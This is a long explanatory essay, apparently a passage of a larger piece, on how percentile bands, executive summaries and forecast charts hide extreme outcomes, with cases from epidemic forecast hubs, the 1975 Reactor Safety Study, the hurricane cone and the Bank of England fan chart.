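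The researchers applied several measures to official simulations for New South Wales from July 2025 to June 2028. Mean unserved energy was 706 MWh, and the median was 504 MWh. The 99% quantile was 2,731 MWh, and the average beyond it (the CVaR) was 3,079 MWh, more than four times the overall mean. About 40% of outages ended within two hours, but 18% lasted more than six hours and 2% more than ten. For a household that depends on electric heating, those percentages may be more informative than the megawatt-hour figures.

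Boland and colleagues suggest that regulators could set limits on several measures at once or combine them into a weighted score. However, they note that CVaR is hard to understand, that setting the weights and thresholds requires judgement, and that too many measures could make it difficult for planners to find the best mix of power plants.

Better measures also depend on the simulations they summarize. In the New South Wales results, the CVaR is only 13% above the 99% quantile, so the simulations contain nothing like the Texas storm. New South Wales may face no such danger, but the simulations use only 11 years of weather and add generator failures at random. Unless extreme weather makes those failures more likely in the model, the CVaR will miss a disaster like the one in Texas.

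## Danish epidemic forecasts and the missing peaks

ERCOT's outlook gives a separate blackout probability for each hour. Epidemiologists often summarise their forecasts in a similar way. They run a model hundreds of times with different plausible assumptions, and each run produces a curve, such as the number of hospital admissions on each day. For each day separately, they rank the values from all the runs and read off percentiles such as the 25th, 50th and 75th. Joining each percentile across the days gives a median line with a band around it.

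Juul, Græsbøll and colleagues (2020) call these percentiles fixed-time statistics in a Danish study, *Fixed-time descriptive statistics underestimate extremes of epidemic curve ensembles*. They showed that the resulting band systematically understates the peaks of the simulated epidemics. This is a serious loss because the height of the peak largely determines whether hospitals run out of beds.

### How the peaks disappear

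The simulated epidemics usually peak on different days. On any one day, most of them are still growing or already declining, so that day's median can be far below each epidemic's peak.

Five invented simulations of an epidemic on an island show the effect. They all follow the same symmetrical curve, but each peaks a week later than the one before:

| New cases | Week 6 | Week 7 | Week 8 | Week 9 | Week 10 |
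|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation A | 4,500 | 2,500 | 1,000 | 300 | 100 |
| Simulation B | 2,500 | 4,500 | 2,500 | 1,000 | 300 |
| Simulation C | 1,000 | 2,500 | 4,500 | 2,500 | 1,000 |
| Simulation D | 300 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 4,500 | 2,500 |
| Simulation E | 100 | 300 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 4,500 |
| Median | 1,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 1,000 |
| 75th percentile | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |

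Every simulation peaks at 4,500 new cases a week, but neither the median nor the 75th percentile ever exceeds 2,500. If the island's hospital can cope with at most 4,000, it has a 20% chance of running out of beds in any particular week shown, but it is certain to run out at some point.

Widening the band to cover every simulation doesn't solve the problem. Its upper edge would reach the right peak, 4,500 cases a week, but would stay there for five weeks. Someone who read that edge as a possible epidemic would expect 22,500 cases over those five weeks, although no simulation has more than 11,500.

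The same weekly percentiles are also consistent with very different risks. Each column would contain the same numbers if one simulation stayed at 4,500 for all five weeks and the other four never exceeded 2,500, but the chance of running out of beds would be 20% instead of 100%. In general, the weekly probabilities of passing a threshold show only that the chance of ever passing it is at least the largest of them and at most their sum.

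### Checking the band against the peaks

A simple way to check a band is to count how many curves have a peak above the 75th percentile for the day on which they peak. If all the epidemics peak on the same day, about 25% of the peaks lie above it. On the island, where each epidemic peaks in a different week, all the peaks lie above it.

The share can be high without most of the epidemics being worse than anything on the chart. A curve that peaks early can exceed the 75th percentile for that day but stay below the band's highest point, which comes several weeks later. Random variation can also raise the share. If simulated admissions fluctuate from day to day, a curve's highest day will tend to be one with an upward fluctuation, so it may lie above the band even when the epidemics have similar timing.

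### Ranking whole curves

Juul and colleagues propose the curve box plot as one remedy. An ordinary box plot marks the middle half of a set of numbers, and a curve box plot does the same for a set of curves. One way to decide which curves are central is to pick a few at random, shade the area between their lowest and highest values on each day, and record how much of every other curve lies inside. After many repetitions, the curves that lie inside the shaded areas most rank as the most central. The chart shows the area covered by the most central 50% or 90% of curves.

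On the island, this method ranks simulation C as the most central, followed by B and D. The area covered by those three reaches 4,500, so the peak is visible again. A stricter method, which counts a curve only if it lies entirely inside the shaded area, cannot rank these simulations because each one has a week when it is higher than all the others.

A curve box plot can still omit a severe epidemic. If one simulation in 100 peaks at 12,000 cases, it will probably rank among the least central, so a plot of the central 50% or 90% will leave it out. The method also treats unusually mild, early and late epidemics as extreme, so the omitted 10% can include those as well as the worst ones. The upper edge still joins values from different curves, so it can suggest a plateau. For simulations B, C and D, it stays at 4,500 for three weeks.

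Some officials may want one representative curve instead of a band. Tomo, Tamano and Yoneoka (2026), in *Estimating Consensus Epidemic Trajectories via a Constrained Power Fréchet Mean*, propose shifting the curves in time to line them up and then finding the curve u that minimises

average of (distance from u to each simulated curve)^q

The result must also satisfy the equations for how people become infectious and stop being infectious. It is a kind of mean when q = 2 and a kind of median when q = 1. In tests based on early COVID-19 estimates, this method gave a single clear peak, whereas the day-by-day mean and median had flattened or multiple peaks. Tomo and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, one extreme curve cannot pull the result arbitrarily far when q = 1. This is useful for finding a typical curve, but it also means that the result may give little sign of a rare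 catastrophe.

### Counting how bad and how long

The other remedy from Juul and colleagues reports the extremes directly. For any number of admissions y and any duration x, they calculate a scenario likelihood:

number of curves with at least y admissions a day for at least x days / total number of curves

They do this for many combinations of x and y and show the results as a heat map. Each cell gives the probability of exceeding a threshold for a given duration.

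In the island example, the likelihood of at least 4,000 cases is 100% for at least one week and zero for at least two weeks. The likelihood of at least 2,500 cases for at least three weeks is 100%. These figures show the peak without a false plateau. The heat map also shows rare disasters. If five curves in an ensemble of 500 exceeded hospital capacity for three weeks, it would show a 1% probability, whereas a 90% curve box plot might omit all five.

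The heat map does not show when the crisis would occur, so a hospital scheduling staff also needs a forecast for each date. The probabilities also depend on the ensemble's assumptions. If every simulation assumes that people do little to avoid infection, a 1% risk in the heat map applies only if that assumption holds, and estimating the overall risk also requires judging how likely the assumption is.

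### Quantiles or whole trajectories

Researchers can calculate these counts only if they have the simulated curves, also called trajectories. During the pandemic, much of the forecasting in Europe and the United States went through hubs, which collect forecasts from many teams in a standard format and combine them. The format was usually a set of quantiles for each week. According to *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub asked for 23 quantiles.

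This format gives managers the quantiles they need to decide how many nurses to schedule in a given week. The files are also small, and teams can take part even if their models produce quantiles directly, without simulating trajectories.

Quantiles are also easy to score. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) explains how to score the intervals that hubs collected. The penalty for a 95% interval is its width plus 40 times the distance by which the outcome misses it. If a team forecasts 100 to 300 admissions and 350 occur, the penalty is 200 + 40 × 50, or 2,200. If the team had forecast 100 to 400, the penalty would have been only 300. The weighted interval score combines such penalties for several intervals, and hubs average it over the weeks.

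However, the weighted interval score does not measure whether a forecast contains realistic epidemics. Bay, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of stochastic trajectory-based epidemic models using the energy score*, simulated 100 epidemics over 60 time points. They made a second set by shuffling the values at each time point among the trajectories. The shuffled trajectories are erratic, but the quantiles at each time point are unchanged. Both sets got the same weighted interval score when compared with another epidemic from the original model.

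The energy score, which is related to the energy distance used to shorten the waterworks forecast, did distinguish them. It is the average distance between the trajectories and the actual epidemic, minus half the average distance between pairs of trajectories. Over 200 repetitions, the realistic set scored better on average. But the energy score shares the energy distance's weakness with rare extremes, so a team that omits a catastrophe with a 1% chance may score only slightly worse.

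Sherratt, Srivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Characterising information gains and losses when collecting multiple epidemic model outputs*, studied the European COVID-19 Scenario Hub, which had switched from collecting quantiles to collecting trajectories. The hub asked teams for up to 100 trajectories for each combination of country, outcome and scenario. The scenarios combined different assumptions about booster campaigns and vaccine effectiveness. The researchers used 5,920 trajectories from five teams, covering Belgium, the Netherlands and Spain for up to a year from July 2022.

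In 10% of these trajectories, total cases or deaths exceeded the previous year's. Weekly quantiles are not enough to calculate this percentage properly, because they do not show which high weeks belong to the same trajectory. The trajectories also let the researchers estimate the number, size and timing of peaks.

Trajectories remain useful after a hub has collected them. Sherratt and colleagues gave more weight to trajectories that had matched the data so far, whatever model or scenario they came from. With all 31 weeks of data, this improved the typical score by 23%, but with only a few weeks it did no better than equal weights, and sometimes worse. In *Adaptive multi-model ensembles for improved epidemic projections and decision support*, Fiandrino, Paolotti and colleagues (2026) test a similar method, which selects trajectories as new data arrive, on American influenza projections for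 two winters.

### What combining models can remove

A hub can also lose the tail when it merges several models into one forecast. Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023) compare two common methods of merging in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*. A linear opinion pool averages the models' probabilities for each outcome. A quantile average, also called a Vincent average, averages the models' values at each quantile, such as the median or the 95% quantile.

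Suppose one model forecasts 100 cases with a standard deviation of 10, and another forecasts 120 with a standard deviation of 5. If both distributions are normal, the quantile average is also normal, with a mean of 110 and a standard deviation of 7.5. It gives a 2.3% chance of more than 125 cases. The linear pool has the same mean but gives an 8.2% chance, because it preserves the second model's warning at half its original strength. Its variance is

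average of the models' variances + variance of their means

and the quantile average loses the second term, which measures the disagreement between the models.

Howerton and colleagues argue that a pool suits models that represent different possible futures, while a quantile average suits models that are noisy estimates of the same distribution. If each model's uncertainty is already about right, pooling makes the combined forecast too wide unless the models all agree.

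Taking the median of the models' quantiles instead of the mean can remove a warning completely. If three models' 99% quantiles are 150, 170 and 2,700 cases, the median is 170, and it would still be 170 if the highest were 27,000. The European scenario projections showed a similar effect. For cases in Spain, Sherratt and colleagues found that two ways of combining the models gave almost the same central forecasts but very different upper ends for the 98% interval. The upper end averaged 1,016 weekly cases per 100,000 people when they combined all the trajectories, and 173 when they took the median of three models' quantiles.

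A linear pool built from the same models' quantiles gave nearly the same result as the trajectories, so most of the loss in Spain came from taking the median rather than from collecting quantiles. The study was also not designed to compare the formats, and some teams cut down their simulations before submitting them. Sherratt and colleagues note that quantiles may be more stable when there are few trajectories.

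Even a linear pool can cut off the tail if it is built from quantiles. *Informing pandemic response in the face of uncertainty*, an evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, assigned zero probability to outcomes outside the range between each model's 1% and 99% quantiles. It also tested a trimmed pool that ignored the two outermost values. The published version, *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, reports that a linear pool was consistently more reliable than any single model while the scenarios' assumptions held, which was for 22 weeks on average, until unanticipated new variants arrived.

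### What hubs collect now

American hubs have begun to accept trajectories, but most still rely on quantiles. Bay and colleagues report that the US Scenario Modeling Hub, which makes longer-term projections, has moved to trajectories. For short-term forecasts, the *COVID-19 Forecast Hub*, run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), requires quantiles of weekly hospital admissions and accepts trajectories as an option. The *RSV forecast hub*, which covers another respiratory virus, has the same rule but is considering combined forecasts built from trajectories. The influenza charts that CDC (2026) published in February still showed weekly 95% bands.

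CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026*, the influenza forecasting project for last winter, offered two ways around the limits of weekly quantiles. Teams could forecast the peak directly, submitting quantiles for the season's highest weekly admissions and a probability for each possible peak week. On the island, the median forecast for the peak would correctly be 4,500. This method requires very little data, but organisers have to choose the question in advance. If they collect only the height and date of the peak, they cannot later work out how long admissions will stay above hospital capacity.

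Teams could also submit exactly 100 trajectories covering the current week and the next three. CDC asked for trajectories whose values belonged together over time, not random draws from each week's quantiles. *Sample output type*, part of hubverse's guide to shared hub formats, explains that a hub can also accept samples that are independent from one date to the next. CDC's condition is essential because independent samples contain no more information about peaks than the quantiles do.

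Four weeks is often too short to include the season's peak, and 100 trajectories represent the tail poorly. A surge with a probability of one in 500 would be missing from about 82% of sets of that size. A team that runs 10,000 simulations could instead submit the duration and severity counts from all of them, but it would need to know which durations and thresholds mattered to the hospitals.

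## The executive summary of the 1975 Reactor Safety Study

Weekly bands on epidemic charts miss the peaks because of how the bands are calculated. A written summary can lose a disaster more simply, by leaving out the worst case or understating the uncertainty. The executive summary of the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in October 1975, did both. The study was the first major attempt to calculate how likely American nuclear power plants were to have a serious accident and how many people such an accident would kill.

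The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, took three years and cost about $4 million. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, directed it. The NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), started the study in 1972, partly because some AEC officials wanted to prove that reactors were safe, according to Thomas Wellock's short history for the NRC, *The Reactor Safety Study*.

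The executive summary is 12 pages long, while the full report has a main volume of about 150 pages and eleven appendices, and is nearly a foot thick. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues pointed out in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978) that the public and policy-makers read the summary far more than any other part. They also found the calculations in the full report very hard to follow, which gave readers another reason to rely on the summary. The AEC's own regulatory staff had suggested clearer explanations in *Review of the Reactor Safety Study* (1974), a year before the report was published.

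### How the study built its probabilities

The most important accident is a core melt, in which the uranium fuel overheats and melts. No commercial reactor of the kind in the study had ever had one, so Rasmussen's team had no past cases to count. They instead broke the accident into steps that happen often enough to measure.

An event tree starts with one failure, such as a power cut, and branches forward according to whether each safety system then works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and traces back to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. The fault trees supply the probabilities for the branches of the event trees.

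One path to a core melt at the Surry plant in Virginia begins when the plant loses its outside electricity supply, which happens about 0.2 times a year. The backup system that helps cool the reactor then has a 0.015% chance of failing, and there is a 20% chance that the outside supply stays off for more than about an hour. The probability of a core melt by this path is 0.2 × 0.00015 × 0.2, or about 1 in 170,000 a year.

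Adding up all the paths gave a probability of about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The team then used 140,000 combinations of possible radioactive releases, weather conditions and numbers of people downwind to calculate the probability of exceeding 10 deaths, 100 deaths and so on.

### What the summary left out

The executive summary of the Reactor Safety Study concluded that the risks from nuclear plants were comparatively small. It estimated that other accidents and natural disasters were "about 10,000 times more likely" than nuclear plants to kill large numbers of people. It put the yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion for someone living near a plant, compared with 1 in 4,000 for motor vehicles and 1 in 2 million for lightning. It also estimated that, with 100 reactors operating, an accident that killed 1,000 people would happen once in a million years, about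 as often as a meteorite would kill that many.

These figures count only people who die within about a year of the accident because, according to a footnote, nobody had comparable data on delayed deaths from other kinds of disaster. But most of the deaths that the study predicted were delayed. According to the averages in the main report, 100 reactors would cause about 0.003 early deaths a year. Each year of operation would also cause roughly two cancer deaths, spread over about 30 years at 0.07 a year. That is still far below the 160 deaths a year from lightning, so the summary was right that the average risk was small by the study's own estimates.

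The comparison with meteorites holds up less well when delayed deaths are counted. A separate table of delayed effects in the summary includes an accident with a chance of 1 in a million per reactor per year, or 1 in 10,000 a year for 100 reactors. That accident would cause 170 fatal cancers a year, or about 5,000 over 30 years. By this count, an accident that kills at least 1,000 people is at least 100 times as likely as a meteorite that does so. Such an accident is still less likely than an air disaster on that scale, for which the summary gives a rate of once in 2,000 years.

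The summary also stopped short of the worst case for delayed effects, but not for early deaths or property damage:

| Consequence of one accident | Worst case in the summary | Worst case in the main report |
|---|---|---|
| Early deaths | 3,300 | 3,300 |
| Property damage | $14 billion | $14 billion |
| Fatal cancers per year | 170 | 1,500 |
| Thyroid nodules per year | 1,400 | 8,000 |
| Genetic effects per year | 25 | 170 |

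Every figure in the last column has a probability of about one in a billion per reactor per year. If 1,500 fatal cancers a year continued for 30 years, about 45,000 people would die, nearly 14 times the highest death toll in the summary. The main report points out that these deaths would be spread among 10 million people, 17,000 of whom die of cancer every year anyway. Statisticians therefore probably could not detect the increase, which would make the deaths hard to attribute to the accident.

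The summary did include error ranges, in notes under its three charts. According to the notes, nuclear accidents could be five times more or less likely than shown, and death tolls could be four times higher or lower. The text and tables, including the odds of 1 in 5 billion, have no ranges. The main report has the same notes but also shows how uncertain some individual estimates were. For example, it puts the chance of an earthquake causing a core melt between 1 in a million and 1 in 100 million per reactor per year.

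Harold Lewis, the physicist who chaired the review, and his colleagues judged the summary a poor description of the report. They found that it did not adequately show the full extent of an accident's consequences or emphasise the uncertainty in the probabilities. Lewis told the NRC that the document was really a public statement that reactors were safe compared with other risks, and that it should not have been attached to the report as a summary.

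The NRC's press release simplified the message further by applying the factor of 10,000 to "fatal accidents" in general, although the summary's comparison was about accidents that kill large numbers of people.

### Why the error ranges were too narrow

Even a faithful summary would have misled readers about the uncertainty, because the ranges in the full report were too narrow. After a year's work, the seven reviewers, who included earlier critics and defenders of the study, could not tell whether its probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that it greatly understated its error ranges. They rejected the overall factor of five as too small and said they did not have time to calculate a better one. In an interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis said he thought Rasmussen agreed that the study had understated its uncertainty.

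Thin data caused part of the problem. In some cases, the team derived a probability distribution from a few data points. They also analysed only two plants in detail and applied the results to 98 others, without widening the ranges to reflect the differences between plants. One of the two plants had an automatic device, which many other reactors lacked, that stopped certain pumps in an emergency and made one kind of core melt ten times less likely.

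The study was also weak on common-cause failures, in which one event disables several systems at once, as the Texas freeze did. In March 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama damaged several safety systems that engineers had thought were independent. Rasmussen's team analysed the fire and estimated that the risk of a core melt from such fires was only about 20% of the risk from all other causes. But the team had treated the timing of the last four relief valves' failure as random, when the valves had failed because their shared air supply ran out.

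The reviewers most harshly criticised a calculation about control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction when they enter the core. The team estimated the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. If the rods fail independently, the probability for all three is 0.0001³, or one in a trillion. If 1% of single failures also involve the other two rods, it is 0.01 × 0.0001, or one in a million. The team took the geometric mean of the two figures, the square root of their product, which is one in a billion. Lewis and colleagues called the lower figure absurd and saw no reason to place the answer midway between the two on a logarithmic scale. An ordinary average would have given about one in 2 million, 500 times the team's figure.

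### Doubt about the model

The control rods show how doubt about a model can dominate the estimated risk of a rare event. The reviewers began with a standard formula for combining several models, of which exactly one is right:

P = Σ Q(M) × P(M)

Here P(M) is the probability of failure according to model M, and Q(M) is the probability that M is the right model. Suppose engineers are 99% sure that the rods fail independently and give the other model a 1% chance. The combined probability of failure is then about 0.01 × one in a million, or one in 100 million. This is 10,000 times the figure from the independent-failure model, and almost all of it comes from the model they gave a 1% chance.

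Doubt about whether a model is correct matters more for rarer events. Suppose the study's worst accident is estimated to have a probability of one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that the true probability is one in a million. Accounting for that chance makes the accident about 11 times as likely. The same doubt about a coin toss would hardly change the odds. This example applies the argument of *Probing the Improbable* to a reactor. It shows why an error range that covers only the uncertainty inside a model can be far too narrow.

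By 1978 the largest commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a core melt. That record rules out very high melt rates but is too short to confirm a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. Frank von Hippel, one of the reviewers, doubted that anyone could use the study's method to show with high confidence that the risk was well below the limit set by operating experience.

Understating the uncertainty can also understate the average risk. The study usually reported medians and assumed log-normal distributions, which have a long tail of high values. If the factor of five marks a 90% range, the mean is about 1.6 times the median. If the true factor were 30, the mean would be about 8.5 times as high as the median. With a median of 1 in 20,000 a year, the average risk of a core melt would rise from about 1 in 12,000 to about 1 in 2,400. The reviewers noted that some readers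 mistook the medians for means and so thought the study predicted fewer failures than it did.

### A summary that must travel with its critique

The NRC accepted the review's findings on 18 January 1979. In a policy statement that its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent to Congress, it withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary and said it did not regard the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable.

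To correct the summary, the NRC ordered its staff to send the review and the policy statement to everyone known to have received the study, and to attach both documents to any copy of the summary or full study they distributed from then on. To correct the use of the numbers, it allowed staff to compare the study's overall nuclear risks with other risks only if they indicated the wide range of uncertainty and mentioned how hard it is to be confident in estimates far below what experience can confirm.

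The second rule was needed because NRC staff were already leaving out the qualifications when they used the study. A staff survey in December 1978, which the NRC lawyer Stephen Lewis (1979) circulated, found that most NRC correspondence about the study did not properly state its uncertainties. The survey identified only three uses of the study that needed reconsideration, but it also raised the question of whether staff had used the results to dismiss safety concerns too easily.

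An attached critique protects only the readers who read it, and someone who had time for only the 12-page summary was unlikely to read a technical review several times as long. A range beside each number is harder to miss, but the NRC could not say how wide the range should be, because the reviewers had not replaced the factor of five. Tom Murley, who later ran the NRC's reactor regulation office, recalled that the new policy "had a chilling effect on the staff", although the NRC had said that it supported wider use of the method.

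### Three Mile Island

Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water through a relief valve that had stuck open. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

The full study had identified the main elements of the Three Mile Island accident. For Surry, which had the same general type of reactor, breaks between half an inch and two inches wide accounted for about a third of the estimated core-melt risk, more than any other cause. The study also found that human error contributed significantly, and it listed relief valves that fail to close among its accident symbols. It was less successful at predicting how these elements would combine. Its table of the leading accidents for this type of reactor includes a stuck-open valve only together with a failure to shut the reactor down, but the reactor at Three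 Mile Island did shut down.

The summary explains that a loss of cooling water can lead to a core melt, but it omits the finding that small leaks contributed most to that risk. This ranking would have been more useful to a regulator than a comparison with meteorites. The omission was only part of the problem, however, because the finding had not sufficiently influenced priorities even at the NRC, which published the full report. Six months before the Three Mile Island accident, Lewis and colleagues warned that the agency's research and regulation did not adequately reflect the importance of small leaks and human error.

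The accident is weak evidence that the study's core-melt estimate was too low. The study put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, which implies only a 1.5% chance of one in 300 reactor-years, or about 7% at the top of the study's error range. But the accident was consistent with the study's conclusion that a core melt would most likely cause few or no deaths among the public.

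The estimates might also have been too high. Lewis and colleagues noted that the team had often chosen cautious values and had given operators too little credit for improvising in an emergency, as operators had at Browns Ferry.

The electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, compared the review with its own 1975 assessments and found little new in it. The method remained in use after the criticism, and in 1989 the NRC published a draft study of five plants that updated and extended the original work.

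The reviewers had recommended the method mainly for comparing one accident path with another, where an error common to both estimates matters less. The method had already proved useful for this in the study, which found that failures of two valves separating high-pressure from low-pressure pipes at Surry accounted for many of the largest potential releases of radioactivity. The team calculated that testing each valve monthly would make their combined failure about 20 times less likely. By the time of the review, the plants with this problem had dealt with it.

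## Bands that leave the tail undrawn: the hurricane cone and the inflation fan chart

The hurricane cone and the Bank of England's fan chart for inflation leave out extreme outcomes under published rules, unlike the summary of the Reactor Safety Study, which left out its worst cases for cancer without telling readers. The cone covers about two-thirds of past forecast errors, and the fan chart covers 90% of expected outcomes. Both charts are blank beyond the edge, so they look the same whether the remaining outcomes are slightly or far worse than the ones shown.

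### Drawing the cone

Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) predict where a hurricane's centre will be at set times over the next five days. They draw a circle around each predicted position, and the outline around all the circles is the cone. The NHC's *Definition of the NHC Track Forecast Cone* (2026) explains that each circle is just large enough to hold two-thirds of the agency's forecast errors at that lead time over the previous five years.

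Forecasts have improved, so the circles have shrunk. The National Hurricane Center's *Definition of the NHC Track Forecast Cone* (2008) gives the earlier sizes for the Atlantic:

| Hours ahead | Radius in 2008 (nautical miles) | Radius in 2026 (nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 67 | 39 |
| 48 | 118 | 62 |
| 72 | 170 | 95 |
| 120 | 305 | 200 |

Better forecasts have shrunk the circles and narrowed the cone, but storms are as likely as before to fall outside, because the rule fixes the share outside the circles at about one in three.

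That share applies to one circle at one time. The 2008 page also estimates that a storm stays inside the cone for all five days roughly 60–70% of the time. A storm that moves in the predicted direction at the wrong speed can miss its circle and still be inside the cone, so staying inside the cone for five days isn't necessarily harder than being inside one circle.

The cone doesn't show how far outside it a storm may go. If forecast errors followed a bell curve in every direction, a storm's centre after five days would be more than 200 nautical miles from its predicted position one time in three, more than 290 one time in ten, and more than 410 one time in 100. The cone would look the same if the worst 1% of errors were instead 800 nautical miles.

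Past errors are a sensible basis for the band because they include times when the forecasting models were wrong, and an ensemble from one of those models could miss such errors. But as Henson (2026) points out in *Check out the brand-new hurricane 'cone of uncertainty' graphics arriving this season*, the method gives every storm in a season the same circles, however easy or hard its path is to predict.

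### What the cone leaves out

The cone covers only the path of the storm's centre. The National Weather Service warns in its *NHC & NWS Tropical Products* guide that the cone does not show which areas are at risk from wind, storm surge (seawater that a storm pushes ashore), tornadoes or flooding rain. Its *Get Ready for Impacts* leaflet tells people not to assume they are safe from storm surge outside the cone. In 2024 flooding from Hurricane Helene's rain killed more than 100 people in and around western North Carolina, far from the coast where the storm had landed.

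Many people assume that the danger ends at the edge of the cone. Henson describes a survey of more than 2,800 Floridians in which nearly half thought the cone showed every path the storm might take. Better-educated people were sometimes more likely to misread parts of the chart. These mistakes matter because so many people rely on the cone. Over five days in 2017, as Hurricane Irma headed for Miami, the cone received over 70% of page views on the Center's website.

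The version of the cone the Center adopted in 2026 also marks inland areas under a hurricane or tropical storm warning. This makes the inland wind risk easier to see, but these warnings do not cover surge or rain.

### Hurricane Ian

Hurricane Ian struck south-western Florida on 28 September 2022 with winds of 130 knots (about 240 km/h). The forecast was a success by the cone's own standard. The official review, *Hurricane Ian* (Bucci, Alaka and colleagues, 2023), reports that the landfall site was inside the cone in every advisory.

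The position within the cone was crucial because Ian was moving roughly parallel to the coast, so a small change in direction moved the landfall a long way. The official forecasts were consistently too far west, and their average error three days ahead was 111 nautical miles, compared with 91 over the previous five years. Henson notes that the central line still pointed to landfall near Tampa Bay less than 36 hours before Ian came ashore near Fort Myers.

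The Center's separate forecasts of storm surge followed the changes in the storm's expected path and strength. For Fort Myers Beach, they gave these heights above ground:

| Forecast issued | Peak surge (feet) |
|---|---|
| 26 September | 4–7 |
| 27 September, morning | 8–12 |
| 28 September, final forecast | 12–18 |
| Actual | 10–15 |

On the evening of 26 September, the Center expected a surge of 5–10 feet around Tampa Bay. Instead, offshore wind pushed the water there more than four feet below the usual low-tide mark. The cone did not show that a shift in the storm's track within it would make such a difference. The surge also reached beyond the cone to Naples, where the water rose 6–9 feet above ground.

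Bucci and colleagues attribute 66 deaths in the United States directly to the storm. Surge killed 41 people, freshwater flooding killed 12, and wind killed four. These figures don't show that the victims had relied on the cone, and the Center had also issued a surge warning for Fort Myers Beach 30 hours before tropical-storm-force winds arrived. But someone who looked only at the cone would have learned nothing about the two hazards that caused most of the direct deaths.

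### The cost of a wider cone

The obvious remedy is to draw more of the distribution, and the National Hurricane Center began testing a 90% cone in 2026. Its *Experimental Tropical Cyclone Forecast Cone Graphic* (2026) explains that the new cone uses ellipses instead of circles. The length of each ellipse depends on errors in the storm's forecast speed, and the width on errors in its forecast direction.

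This separation makes the change less of a problem than it sounds. Robbie Berg of the Center told Henson that most of the error four or five days ahead is in the storm's timing, so the new cone is longer but not much wider. A much wider cone would include more people year after year without a storm hitting them, and they might stop paying attention.

The Center expects a storm to be inside each ellipse 90% of the time, but that figure may be too high. If errors in speed and direction are independent and follow bell curves, and each axis reaches the 90th percentile of its own error, the ellipse contains only about 74% of positions, because a storm can have fairly large errors of both kinds at once. The Center may adjust the axes to allow for this. If it doesn't, 90% better describes the chance that the storm stays between the sides of the cone, which depends little on timing.

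Even a true 90% cone would omit one storm in ten, and it would still show only the path of the centre. Two other products forecast the hazards themselves. One gives the probability that winds at each location will exceed a threshold, such as hurricane force, over five days. The other is a surge map, which the National Hurricane Center's *Products and Services Update for 2026 Hurricane Season* (2026) describes as a reasonable worst case for any individual location. The map shows the water level with a 10% chance of being exceeded at each place, based on an ensemble of simulated storms.

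The 10% applies to one location at a time, like a weekly percentile on an epidemic chart. If surges in ten towns varied independently, the chance that at least one would exceed its mapped level would be 65%, but if they all rose and fell together, it would be 10%. An emergency manager responsible for the whole coast needs to know which case is closer to the truth, and the map does not show this.

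### The inflation fan chart

The Bank of England sets British interest rates and tries to keep inflation at 2%. Its quarterly inflation forecasts show a central projection inside a fan of shaded bands that widen over time. In the Bank's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for November, 30 outcomes in 100 should fall in the darkest band and 30 in each of two pairs of lighter bands. The other ten should fall outside the fan, on the plain background.

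Suppose the top edge of the fan is three percentage points above the central projection, and inflation has a 5% chance of exceeding it. If the forecast errors follow a normal distribution, inflation has a 1% chance of being more than 4.2 points above the projection. If they follow a t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has a heavier tail, it has a 1% chance of being more than 5.8 points above. The top edge of the fan is the same in both cases, although the Bank might want to prepare quite differently for them.

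The Bank sets the width of the fan from its forecast errors since 2004, but leaves out those from the pandemic because they were exceptional. This probably matters most for the chart of economic growth, since output collapsed and rebounded in 2020. Leaving out those errors keeps the fan from being too wide in ordinary years. But the 90% figure then applies only if there is no comparable shock, much as ERCOT's outage figures applied only if the failures of February 2021 did not recur.

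*Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK* (Aikman, Bidder and colleagues, 2025) found that the probabilities in the Bank's inflation fan charts were fairly accurate, though those for growth were less so. Quantile regression, which estimates each quantile of the forecast directly from economic conditions, did better than the fan charts in some respects, especially in the tails. This suggests that the Bank could improve its estimates of extreme outcomes, but a chart that stops at 90% would show readers only part of the improvement.

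### Bernanke's case for scenarios

After several years of unusually large forecast errors, the Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting in 2023. *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024) recommended abolishing the fan charts.

At the time, the committee that sets interest rates could widen the fan or tilt it towards higher or lower inflation. Bernanke found that these adjustments had little basis in data and gave a false sense of precision. The committee also did not consistently carry an adjustment from one chart to another, although a greater risk of high inflation should also affect the forecasts for growth and unemployment. Making the charts consistent would take hundreds of simulations, which Bernanke considered impractical. The public paid the charts little attention,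 so they failed to teach people that forecasts are uncertain.

Bernanke proposed replacing the fan charts with a record of past errors, a written discussion of the risks and a few scenarios chosen to suit the circumstances. A scenario can show why inflation might rise and how the Bank would respond. A fan chart might show a 5% chance of inflation above 7%, but not what would cause it. High oil prices and rapid wage growth could both push inflation that high, and they might require different interest rates.

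The Bank said it would accept all 12 of Bernanke's recommendations, according to MNI's *Bernanke Review Tells BOE To Shift To Scenario Analysis*. In April 2026, with war in Iran making energy prices very uncertain, it replaced its single forecast with three scenarios, as Reuters (2026) reported. By November it had returned to a central projection, accompanied by two scenarios:

| Inflation in the last quarter | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
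|---|---|---|---|
| Central projection | 4.0% | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| Adverse inflation | 5.5% | 3.0% | 2.2% |
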